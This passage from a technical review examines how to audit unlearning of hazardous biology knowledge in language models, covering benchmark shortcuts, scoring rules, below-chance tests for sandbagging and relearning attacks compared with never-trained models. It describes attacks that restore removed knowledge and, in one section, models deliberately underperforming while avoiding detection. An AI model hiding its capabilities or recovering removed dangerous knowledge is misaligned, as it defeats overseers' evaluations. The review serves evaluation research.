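| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

(The strong filter's figures are slightly inconsistent: its two subset scores add up to 500 correct answers, while its overall score implies 508.)

The filtered models score 12 and 13 standard deviations above chance on all questions. On the robust questions they score about six above, which a guessing model would do less than once in a hundred million tries. A test of whether accuracy exceeds 25% would therefore detect knowledge in models that had seen hardly any of the material. An unlearned model could fail the same test even if the unlearning was nearly perfect.

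However, the filtered models may have learned some of the answers. The term list missed about 2% of the relevant documents in a labeled test collection. It probably misses a larger share of relevant ordinary web pages, because O'Brien and colleagues took the collection's web pages from those the list had already flagged. The filtered models also learned general biology, which helps them rule out wrong options. Their scores of 34% to 35% therefore reflect test-taking skill, inference and perhaps a little of the knowledge the filter was meant to remove, in unknown proportions.

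Even so, these scores affect how to interpret the 2024 audit by Łucki and colleagues. Their RMU model scored 29.9% before any attack, ten points below the filtered models on the same questions, so that score is hardly evidence of remaining knowledge. After training on five examples, it scored 62.4%, higher than any score obtained without the question, so the audit's verdict on RMU still holds. The NPO model is harder to judge because its three scores after attack range from 45.1% to 47.4%, about what the longest-answer rule achieves. The attacks may have restored little more than an ability to take tests.

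Training a model on false information can also raise its score. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to rewrite biology papers with false content, then trained their filtered models on the rewritten papers, and scores often went up. They suspect that training on text that resembles biology writing made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions.

### Removing the shortcuts

One fix is to drop the shortcut questions and use only the 868 robust ones. This removes many of the cues but not all, because a question stays in the test if even one of the three options-only models got it wrong. Subtracting the 405 questions all three models got right from each model's total leaves Llama 3.3 with 33.5% of the robust subset correct, Llama 4 Scout with 28.7% and OLMo 2 with 26.8%, all without seeing the question. The filtered models, which did see the question, score only about a percentage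 point higher than Llama 3.3.

Using only the robust subset also discards useful questions. The unfiltered model beats the filtered ones by 17 to 24 points on the shortcut questions, but by only about nine on the robust questions. Knowledge of the material apparently helps more on the discarded questions. One of these is about the enzyme that copies the influenza virus's genome. The correct option is the longest, but a model with some knowledge of virology could also identify it as the only sensible description of such an enzyme.

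Another repair is to hide the options. In this format, which researchers call cloze, the model sees only the question. The auditor computes the probability it gives to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice:

score(answer) = (1/L) × Σ log P(token i | question and earlier tokens), summed over the answer's L tokens.

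A model that isn't shown the options can't compare them or notice that one stands out. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "Both A and C" among the answers, which left 1,076. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the strongly filtered one 24.4% and the weakly filtered one 26.8%. With this many questions, a model must score a little over 27% to be statistically above chance, so neither filtered model is.

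The same two models score far above chance in one format and indistinguishably from it in the other. The cloze result is a more plausible measure of their knowledge, but the format is also less sensitive. The unfiltered model's lead over 25% shrinks from 18 points on the robust questions to 11 on the cloze questions, so removing the shortcuts could also hide a small amount of knowledge. In addition, 25% may not be the right chance level for cloze questions, since some answers are more natural English than others.

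O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered models were just unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. They applied the term list to nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, then gave the unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice on them. Both models gained about two percentage points on the robust questions, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gap between the models. But two points is most of the distance between 25% and the threshold for 868 questions, and a recovery attack that uses multiple-choice examples provides the same kind of practice.

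### Measuring the floor with the question removed

An auditor can also keep every question, ask each one with and without the question text, and use the score without the text as the baseline. Balepur and colleagues recommend reporting this score alongside the usual one. Because both scores come from the same questions, the test should compare them in pairs. Let b be the number of questions the model gets right only when it sees the question text, and c the number it gets right only when it doesn't. If the text makes no difference, each of these b + c questions is equally likely to count toward b or c, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability one half.

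For example, if b = 130 and c = 95 on the robust subset (invented numbers), including the question raises accuracy by four percentage points, and p is about 0.012. The auditor can conclude that the model uses the question, even if the options contain cues to the answer.

This floor can be too high, because a model may use real knowledge to answer without the question. Balepur and colleagues asked Llama 2 to guess the missing question from the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which it chose correctly and its guessed question had an answer among the options. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the original. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also warns that success without the question doesn't prove that a test is flawed. To account for this, *BenchMarker* (2026) has three models answer without the question. If most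 of them succeed, it counts this as a shortcut only if the question they infer differs from the real one.

The floor can also be too low, since general biology knowledge helps once the model can see the question. It also varies between models. Balepur and colleagues found that larger models tended to do better without the question, and *Test-Time Reasoners* reports that such scores have risen since. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four recent open models score between 78% and 86% on WMDP-Bio. An unlearned version of one of them could probably guess from the options better than O'Brien and colleagues' small models can, so an auditor should measure the floor again for each model.

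### Answers in an invalid format

The binomial test assumes that the model always chooses one of the four options. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, let models write their own answers and accepted only the letters A to D. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B gave valid answers to only 470 of the WMDP-Bio questions (36.9%), and 182 of those answers were correct. It responded to the other questions with refusals, explanations or gibberish. Its score depends heavily on how the auditor treats these invalid responses.

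| Scoring rule | Score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Count valid answers only | 38.7% | 25% |
| Count invalid answers as wrong | 14.3% | 9.2% |
| Give each invalid answer a quarter of a point | 30.1% | 25% |
| Take the most probable of the four letters | 30.2% | 25% |

If invalid answers count as wrong, the score expected from guessing also falls, because a guessing model can get credit only when it gives a letter. An auditor who compared 14.3% with 25% would wrongly conclude that the model did worse than guessing. The quarter-point rule keeps the average guessing score at 25% but makes scores vary less, so the ordinary threshold of 27.1% is too strict. A threshold of about 26.2% would be right for this model.

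On the questions with invalid answers, the correct letter was the most probable one only 25.2% of the time. The letter probabilities therefore don't support taking the high accuracy on valid answers as a sign that the model knows the other answers and is withholding them. The valid answers may come from the questions on which RMU disturbed the model's activations least. In that case, the 470 questions are not a fair sample, and 38.7% overstates the model's accuracy. That figure is also slightly lower than the filtered models' scores on the whole test.

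A recovery attack can make a model give more valid answers without recovering any knowledge. When Jang and colleagues translated the questions into Hindi, one run raised the share of valid answers to 51.6%. The score rose from 14.3% to 17.6% with invalid answers counted as wrong, but stayed at about 30% when measured by the probabilities of the answer letters. They also put a passage of meaningless Hindi before the English question for a model unlearned with a different method, ELM (erasure of language memory). That model's score rose from about 30% to 57% by either measure, which a change of format cannot explain.

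Giving the model an option to decline leaves fewer answers to score. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP-Bio, an apology for not knowing the answer. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time, an RMU model 62.5% and an NPO model 94.2%. The NPO model therefore gave a real answer to only about 75 questions, and it must get 35% of them right to score significantly above chance. Scoring the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters avoids this loss. The auditor should choose the scoring rule before the test and report the share of valid answers next to the score.

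### A model that always picks one letter

Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it gives the same letter every time. Its score is then the share of questions for which that letter is correct. This is 25% if the answer key is balanced, but keys are not always balanced. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write questions on topics related to WMDP-Bio. The correct answer was C for 44.1% of them, B for 37.6%, A for 10.2% and D for 8.1%. A model that always picked C would score far enough above 25% to seem knowledgeable, while always picking D would give a score low enough to suggest that the model was avoiding correct answers.

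More generally, if a model chooses letter l with frequency q_l, regardless of the question, and the key contains it with frequency k_l, the expected score is

Σ q_l × k_l, summed over the four letters.

On this key, a model that picks C 70% of the time and each other letter 10% would score about 36%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that the imbalance doesn't affect their results because they compare models before and after unlearning on the same questions. That holds only if unlearning leaves the model's preference for particular letters unchanged. Randomly shuffling the options of every question is safer. Any rule based only on position then has exactly a one in four chance of being right on each question, so the binomial thresholds apply. Shuffling doesn't remove any advantage a model gets from picking the longest answer.

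### Scores below chance

Clinicians use forced-choice tests to detect people who pretend to have lost their memory. Someone with real memory loss gets about half of two-option questions right. A score well below half suggests that the person recognizes the right answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies this reasoning to language models that deliberately do badly on a test. On WMDP-Bio, a score of 292 or fewer out of 1,273 (22.9%) is significantly below chance at the 5% level. An unlearning method that trains a model away from the correct answers could produce such a score while leaving the model able to identify them.

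A below-chance score should be interpreted as cautiously as a high one. If the longest answer is correct 46% of the time, a model that knows no biology but avoids that answer and picks at random among the other three gets only 18% right. Invalid answers can also push the score below chance, so the auditor must first check that the model chose an option every time.

A score at chance does not rule out concealment. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which researchers told small language models to underperform. None of the 12 combinations tested fell significantly below chance. The models instead shifted toward certain answer positions, which lowers accuracy even if they cannot identify the correct answers. An auditor can check the chosen answer letters for this shift, although a more capable model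 might be able to imitate the usual distribution of letters while underperforming.

### Questions that share a fact

The binomial formula assumes that the answers to different questions are independent. When two questions depend on the same fact, a model that knows the fact will probably get both right, and a model with a mistaken belief about it will get both wrong. Even a model with no relevant knowledge may be misled by the same cue in both questions. The average score from guessing stays the same, but scores vary more by chance, so the thresholds in the table are too low.

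If the questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between correct answers within a group, the test is worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to assign a topic to each WMDP-Bio question and found 584 distinct topics, or about 2.2 questions per topic. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,273 questions are worth about 800, and the threshold rises from 27.0% to 27.5%. In the extreme case of ρ = 1, they are worth 584 and the threshold is 27.9%. Questions on one topic often test different facts, so the true correlation is probably well below 1.

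The correction for correlated questions is small on a long test, but on a short one it can change whether a score counts as above chance. A score of 50 out of 157 (31.8%) gave p = 0.032 assuming independent questions. With the same grouping and ρ = 0.5, the 157 questions are equivalent to about 99 independent ones, the threshold is about 32.2%, and the score no longer passes. The correction also widens confidence intervals. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives its own model's score as 78.1%, plus or minus 2.3 points, which matches the formula for independent questions. With ρ = 0.5, the margin would be about 2.9 points.

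Deeb and Roger deleted questions to reduce overlap, mainly so that training on some facts would not reveal others. They removed questions built from a common template and any that scored too close to another on a text-similarity measure. This left 785 of 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity, and they say that most of the deleted ones did not really overlap. Deleting so many questions greatly reduces statistical power. An auditor who only needs a correct margin of error can keep every question and estimate the margin by resampling whole topics instead of single questions.

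## Comparing recovery with a model that never learned the material

A score after an attack mixes what the unlearned model still held with what the attack taught it. An auditor can separate the two by running the same attack on a comparable never-trained model. Both models get the same attack data and the same budget, and the auditor counts only the difference between their scores afterwards:

excess recovery = s_U − s_R,

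where s_U is the unlearned model's score after the attack and s_R is the never-trained model's. The never-trained model's score after the attack thus serves as the floor.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to define ideal unlearning. After an attack, the unlearned model should be no more accurate on the forget set than a retrained model after the same attack. The paper measures accuracy on forget-set examples that the attack did not use, since almost any model can learn the examples it trains on.

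The comparison uses final scores rather than score increases because unlearning can push a model's starting score below that of a never-trained one. Suppose an attack takes the unlearned model from 25% to 40% and the never-trained model from 34% to 40%. The unlearned model's score rises by nine points more, but an attacker would gain nothing by starting from that model because both end at 40%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also treats increases as hard to interpret when starting accuracies differ, and compares unlearning methods at points where those accuracies nearly match.

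### Why a rise in score is not enough

Measurements of the unlearned model alone can't show how much of its improvement comes from relearning and how much from fresh learning. Feng and colleagues recommend attacks that add as little new information to the model as possible. Such attacks limit fresh learning, while comparison with a model that never learned the material measures it.

A relearning attack can teach a model a lot about material it never trained on. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports relearning attacks on image classifiers that had either forgotten one class of images or never trained on it. The table gives average accuracy on that class, in percent, before and after one of the attacks. SCRUB is an unlearning method that keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's on the retain set and pushes them away from the original's on the forget set.

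| Image collection | Retrained, before | Retrained, after | SCRUB, before | SCRUB, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 69.9 | 1.1 | 63.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.0 | 84.6 | 0.6 | 77.0 |

The SCRUB model rose from 1% to 63% on CIFAR-100, but the retrained model, which had nothing to recover, rose even further. The SCRUB model's rise alone therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed.

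An attack can also raise a model's score by teaching it how to take the test. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to a model's activations that made it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes on other questions. The attack was surprisingly effective on their filtered models, which had hardly seen the material, in the multiple-choice format, but not in the cloze format, which hides the options. They suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions. If they had not tested the filtered models, they might have mistaken the higher scores for recovered biology knowledge.

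### Fixed budget or fixed score

Auditors commonly summarize a matched attack either by fixing the budget and comparing scores, as in the formula above, or by fixing a target score and comparing how much training each model needs to reach it. If the unlearned model needs an amount T_U and the never-trained model needs T_R, the relearning speed is T_R / T_U. A value of 1 means that the unlearned model had no head start.

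In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how much training models needed to reach a fixed score. They trained language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They also used RMU, an unlearning method, to remove biology from a model. They then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology (its average error in predicting the next token) fell to that of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

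The RMU model caught up after 13 million tokens of biology, about a tenth of the roughly 137 million in the full training set. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the strictly filtered one 92 million, both well over half of the full amount. The unlearned model therefore relearned about seven times as fast as the filtered models.

The two summaries can rank models differently. Shilov and colleagues tested their own method, which steers biology into a small part of the network during training and then deletes that part. For the first 150 steps of the attack, the resulting model had a higher loss on biology than the strictly filtered one, but both reached the target at step 350. The new method therefore looks more resistant with a budget of 100 steps, but the two are equal when compared by the number of steps needed to reach the target. An auditor should fix the budget or target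 in advance and publish the whole loss curve.

If a run never reaches the target, the auditor should record it as needing more than the budget, as medical researchers do with patients who outlive a trial. Leaving it out makes the never-trained models seem to learn faster than they do, which favors the developer. Suppose three of five never-trained models reach the target after 80, 90 and 110 million tokens, and two have not reached it when the attack stops at 120 million. The average of the completed runs is 93 million, but the median of all five is 110 million. When more than half the runs fall short, the median is unknown, and the auditor can report only a lower bound on relearning speed. A log-rank test uses both complete and incomplete runs, comparing the share still short of the target at each budget. If neither model reaches the target, the auditor has to compare scores at the final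 budget.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, avoid the problem by adding up a model's errors during the attack:

delay = Σ (error after t steps − lowest achievable error), summed over t from 0 to K.

This sum can be computed even if the model never reaches a target, but a high starting error increases it even if the model then learns quickly. Tran and Woo also try to make the delay as large as possible, whereas a matched comparison only tests whether the delay is shorter than that of a model never trained on the material.

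### Results from matched attacks

Siddiqui and colleagues tested relearning with an attack that need not include any forgotten material. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and then applied unlearning to 500 atypical pictures of airplanes, which a model tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. Several methods, including SCRUB, lowered accuracy on these pictures to about 50%, close to that of a model retrained without them. The researchers then attacked both kinds of model by training them on the retain set only. Accuracy on the 500 pictures rose to nearly 100% for the unlearned models but stayed at about 50% for the retrained model.

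The excess recovery is about 50 percentage points, and the attack data cannot have supplied it directly. The retrained model's 50% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories.

The result holds only for atypical examples. A retrained model already classifies typical airplanes almost perfectly, so an attack can't show that an unlearned model retained knowledge of them. When Siddiqui and colleagues added 100 of the forgotten airplanes to the attack, the retrained model also improved somewhat on the other forgotten airplanes, so only the amount by which the unlearned model outscored it counted as evidence of retained knowledge.

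In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can behave like one that never learned the material and still relearn it faster. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs nearly matched. But when they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster.

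The researchers also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the same English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the model it imitated, so imitation does not explain the head start. The bilingual model's weights apparently still held something useful for Korean. The pattern was the same in an arithmetic experiment, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

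For dangerous knowledge, the best evidence on fresh learning comes from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which have 6.9 billion parameters. To attack the models, they fine-tuned them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only small added matrices. They report that filtering withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after training. The attack stopped at a fixed budget, so the results don't show how much fine-tuning a more persistent attacker would need.

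They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as Siddiqui and colleagues used only retained images. The filtered models' scores did not change, but models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on forbidden topics, quickly lost their protection. Wikipedia text on other subjects teaches little about biological weapons, so most of that recovery must have come from knowledge already in the weights.

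These results strengthen the case against RMU in the 2024 audit, where five examples raised the score by more than 30 points. They cannot replace a matched attack, because the models and attack data were different. A matched attack would have required a version of Zephyr-7B trained without the biology material.

In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) found that an unlearned model can regain either more or less of a forgotten class than a model retrained without it. They tried to remove the digit 1 from an image generator trained on handwritten numbers (MNIST) and male faces from one trained on celebrity portraits (CelebA). They trained each unlearned model, and a model retrained without the forgotten class, on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps. They then generated 128 images and counted how many a classifier assigned to that class. Their statistic is the increase in this count for the unlearned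 model divided by the increase for the retrained model. They publish only the ratios, but the whole numbers of images in the table are consistent with them. The table omits one ruined model.

| Forgotten class | Increase, unlearned models | Increase, retrained model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 29 to 35 images | 111 images | 0.26 to 0.32 |
| Male faces | 93 to 107 images | 70 images | 1.33 to 1.53 |

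Every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained model on the faces, which suggests that traces of the forgotten class remained, but less on the digits. Mandal and Gottwald take the lower recovery as a sign that unlearning succeeded on the digits, but resistance to recovery can have another cause.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) deliberately made language models resist learning medical material. They filtered medical documents out of the training text and, at regular intervals, also trained the models away from some of the removed documents. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model's loss on them, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. Slow relearning can therefore come from training against a subject, and an unlearned model that resists an attack may still differ greatly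 from one that never learned the material. It would still pass an audit that measures only excess recovery under that attack.

Glarou and Jaggi's model with filtering alone needed 0.1 million tokens, while the filtered models of Shilov and colleagues needed about 90 million. The difference may be partly because a model lowers its loss on medical articles just by adapting to their style. Whether an amount of training is small or large depends on the experiment, so each audit needs its own models that never learned the material.

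### Making the comparison fair

A damaged model can seem to have forgotten the material because it recovers little under attack. The model missing from the table above, which was made to forget the digit 1 by plain gradient ascent, recovered nothing under attack, but it also no longer produced recognizable digits. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same problem among 11 altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points under attack, while versions whose general behavior had collapsed regained little.

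The auditor should therefore compare models of similar general ability. Shilov and colleagues did this for their own method, which had slightly weakened the model. They attacked earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, where loss on general text was equally high. Later in the attack, their model's curve merged with the weakly filtered model's.

A model that never learned the material can also be too weak, because removing text leaves less to train on. O'Brien and colleagues reused some of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Whether to make up for the removed data in this way depends on the reason for unlearning. In *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, Ye (2026) studied what happens to models that forecast how much share prices will fluctuate when a firm's license to one year of data expires. Ye did not replace the missing year, because the firm could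 not have done so either. Ye also deleted the same amount of data at random. This hardly changed how well the models fitted the deleted data, so the effect of removing the crisis year 2020 was not simply due to having less data.

If the filter misses some of the material, the supposedly never-trained model has a head start too, which shrinks the excess recovery and biases the result in the developer's favor. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from training text either by dropping whole documents or by blanking out individual tokens. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model unlearned with RMU needed 1.5 times fewer tokens to recover than the document-filtered model, but 13 times fewer than the token-filtered one. The same unlearned model therefore seems much closer to never-trained when the comparison model was made by document filtering.

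A filter that removes too much has the opposite effect. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed chemistry and medicine along with biology, and a model without those subjects may learn biology more slowly for reasons unrelated to the forget set. An auditor can get a range by using one filter that is probably too narrow and another that is probably too broad. In that experiment the range was 85 to 92 million tokens, so the choice of filter hardly affected the conclusion about RMU.

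The attacker must also put equal effort into the unlearned model and the never-trained one. Identical settings do not guarantee this, because a learning rate that works well on the unlearned model may work badly on the never-trained one. Glarou and Jaggi instead searched for the learning rate and schedule that broke each model fastest. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates on every model and used the most successful at each point. Each model must also get the same number of tries. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs on one model will on average be about three points above a single run on an equally good model.

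### Variation between training seeds

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A single model that never learned the material reflects only one seed, and one trained with a different seed might have scored several points higher after the same attack.

Ye measured this variation by training ten models with each year of data and ten without it, in 100 combinations of model type, deleted year and training period. The separation statistic is

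d′ = (mean loss without the data − mean loss with the data) / pooled standard deviation,

where each loss is a model's average error on the deleted year and the standard deviation describes the variation between seeds. A large d′ means that deletion makes far more difference than the seed does. It ranged from −0.4 to 14.0, and 17% of the combinations were below 2. If both groups follow bell curves with equal spread, a d′ of 2 means that one model drawn from each group will be in the wrong order about 8% of the time. At a d′ of 1, this happens 24% of the time.

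Ye compared models without attacking them, but the same statistic applies to scores after an attack. Adding test questions measures each model more precisely, but estimating how much the models differ from one another requires more training runs.

In Mandal and Gottwald's experiment on faces, the closest unlearned model gained 93 images and the retrained model gained 70. Chance in generating 128 images would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. But they ran the attack only once on each model, so this calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs.

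With several never-trained models, the auditor can calculate a prediction interval, the range in which one more such model would probably fall. Suppose m never-trained models have an average score of x̄ after the attack, with a standard deviation of s. If their scores follow a bell curve, a new never-trained model will score below

x̄ + t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

If m models trained without the material differ only in random seed, and their scores are normally distributed with sample average x̄ and standard deviation s, another such model will score at or below x̄ + t·s·√(1 + 1/m) 95% of the time, where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the square root, the 1 accounts for variation in the new model's score and the 1/m for uncertainty about the average. An unlearned model that scores above this limit has recovered more than the seed alone is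 likely to explain. The table gives the limit for an invented case with an average of 35% and a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Never-trained models | Standard deviations above average | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.73 | 50.5% |
| 3 | 3.37 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 2.34 | 39.7% |
| 10 | 1.92 | 38.8% |
| 20 | 1.77 | 38.5% |

The limit can't be calculated from only one model that never learned the material, because a standard deviation requires at least two. Going from two models to five lowers the limit by almost 11 points, while going from 10 to 20 hardly changes it.

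A confidence interval for the average would be unsuitable for setting the limit because it narrows toward zero width as the auditor adds models, even though individual models continue to vary. With ten never-trained models, an auditor who used the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval as the limit would reject about 30% of new never-trained models.

If it seems doubtful that the scores follow a bell curve, the auditor can use ranks instead. Suppose the unlearned model scores higher than all m never-trained models. If it were another never-trained model, it would have a 1/(m + 1) probability of ranking first, so the auditor needs at least 19 never-trained models to reach a p-value of 0.05. Ye's ten models would give 0.09.

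Having few never-trained models favors the developer under the prediction interval, which assumes that unlearning succeeded, but works against the developer under the tolerance null. With a tolerance of five points and the numbers above, the unlearned model must score no more than 33.3% if there are three never-trained models, which is below their average, and no more than 36.1% if there are ten. This calculation assumes that the unlearned model's score varies as much between seeds as the never-trained models' scores do.

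The auditor also has to repeat the training, not only the attack. Glarou and Jaggi averaged their main results over three runs of the attack but, as they acknowledge, trained each model from scratch only once. O'Brien and colleagues' four attack runs have the same limitation. Repeating an attack on one model shows how much the attack varies but not how much training does, so a prediction interval calculated from those runs alone will usually be too narrow. Very large differences, such as a sevenfold gap in relearning speed, are much less likely to be due to the seed than differences of a few points.

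### The cost of never-trained models

One objection is that this comparison is unaffordable for the largest models. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a prediction interval needs several such runs. Even with a model of only 675 million parameters, Mandal and Gottwald left their third image collection out of the comparison because retraining cost too much. Another objection is that a developer with a good model that was never trained on the material could release it instead of unlearning.

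The objection that retraining takes too much computing has little force for smaller models. Retraining one of Ye's forecasting models takes 3 to 18 minutes, and the whole study, with 3,200 pairs of models, took about 600 hours of graphics processor time. If a language model was trained on the forget set only in a late round, as in TOFU, the auditor has to repeat only that round. The attack also takes relatively little computing. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on biology took about 17 hours on two processors.

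A developer could also test an unlearning method on small models before applying it to a large one. This would expose a method that fails everywhere, but a good result on small models may not hold for the large one. In Ye's study, only one of 12 combinations of model type and unlearning method stayed close to retraining in every training period. Results also depend on model size. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the extra training needed to undo their suppression, relative to filtering alone, grew from three times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at one billion. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and also found that filtering set larger models back further. Relearning speed on a small model is therefore poor evidence of the exact figure for a frontier model, and an auditor of a frontier model will usually need some substitute for the never-trained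 model.

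## What can replace a never-trained model

An auditor rarely has a never-trained model to compare with when the facts come from a large model's original training. The substitutes all use the unlearned model itself. The auditor chooses attack data or test facts that make it possible to calculate, or measure with little compute, what a model without the knowledge would score. Each substitute depends on an assumption about the facts.

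### Training on some facts and testing on others

Each of Deeb and Roger's forget sets has 785 facts in five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some of the facts doesn't help anyone guess the rest. After unlearning all five groups, they attack the model by training it on four of them (628 facts) and testing it on the fifth. If the training facts reveal nothing about the test facts, any score above the floor must come from knowledge still in the weights. The attacker can also train for a long time without teaching the model the test answers, which helps against methods designed to slow down further training. When Deeb and Roger attacked one such method, RepNoise, they searched widely over training settings and recovered as much accuracy as they got by training the original model.

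Three of the datasets cover knowledge from original training: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from many subjects, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. On these three, Deeb and Roger found that at least 88% of the original model's accuracy returned. This figure is a ratio of raw scores, so it includes lucky guesses. The fourth dataset contains the invented birthdays, whose years were drawn at random.

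The birthdays also allow a direct check of the assumption. Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and its highest accuracy on the test group was 31.2% (49 of 157 questions). A model that guesses would get at least 49 right in a little under 5% of single runs. Because 31.2% was the best score they could get rather than the result of a single run, it is unsurprising, and the floor for birthdays appears to be close to 25%.

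They report this check only for the birthdays. For the other three datasets, the assumption rests on how they selected the questions. Real facts can share patterns that are hard to spot. For example, the options for the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. If the false years usually fall on both sides of the true one, a model trained on 628 such questions could learn to avoid the earliest and latest options, which might raise its score to as much as 50%.

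Small flaws in the data can also change the result. In an early version of the birthdays dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the forgotten information. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, the attack no longer recovered most of the information after two of the three unlearning methods.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether the attack can find knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, but the untouched first half still held them, and the attack brought accuracy back to 83%. They warn that the attack could still miss facts that are each hidden in a different place, so a low score is weaker evidence that knowledge is gone than a high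 score is that it remains. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still uses the test, applying it to Llama-3.1-8B with 80% of the facts for training and 20% for testing. The table gives percent accuracy on the test facts. MLP breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. The two additions steer unlearning away from the directions in which the model's activations vary most, because further training easily reverses changes in those directions.

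| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 64.0 | 57.6 | 68.4 |
| RMU, after attack | 49.8 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| MLP breaking, after attack | 58.8 | 55.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP breaking with both additions, after attack | 26.4 | 31.6 | 30.9 |

The last row partly makes up for the missing check on real facts. If the test facts could be inferred from the training facts, every model should improve on the test. But the model in the last row stayed between 26% and 32%, although its general knowledge was almost intact. The training facts therefore probably teach little about the test facts, unless this unlearning method also made the model slower to learn. This result supports Deeb and Roger's interpretation of their 88%.

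### Learning a pattern instead of a fact

Invented facts are not always independent either. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, ten for each author, and trained the small language model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it cannot have known the answers, but its accuracy on questions outside the training set still rose significantly. Feng and colleagues call this spurious generalization and conclude that an attack that trains only on retained TOFU authors may teach a model something about the forgotten ones.

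Part of the improvement may simply come from training on questions about the same authors as the held-out questions. The paper treats each question as being about a different person, but there are ten questions per author, and it doesn't report splitting them by author. With a random split, about 37% of the held-out questions would share an author with at least one training question if there were 100 training questions, and about 93% would if there were 500. Training could also have taught Phi-1.5 how to answer multiple-choice questions, or patterns typical of the language model that generated them.

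The effect seems to depend on the question format. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on TOFU questions and answers that never mentioned certain books, then asked it for the missing titles, and it got none right. Training on questions about other people can help a model choose the right option, but it can hardly help it produce the exact title of an invented book. Open questions therefore give a baseline score near zero, though they may miss knowledge too weak to produce a correct answer.

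In either format, an auditor can measure the floor by running the attack on a model that could not have learned the test facts. For TOFU, any model older than the benchmark works. For biology, the auditor could use the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, although an audited model of a different size or design might gain more or less from the same attack.

### How much a prompt could carry

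Feng and colleagues raise a similar objection to prompt attacks. The optimized text with which Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9% was 100 tokens long. The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so such a text can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Feng and colleagues estimate the information in the correct answers, at an accuracy of roughly 55%, as

1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

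The text is therefore long enough to contain the answers, and the higher score might reflect information the attack supplied. The estimate favors the attack's defenders by overstating the information needed, because it counts two bits for every correct answer, including those a model would get by guessing. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 55% requires only about 0.29 bits per question, or about 370 bits in total.

 

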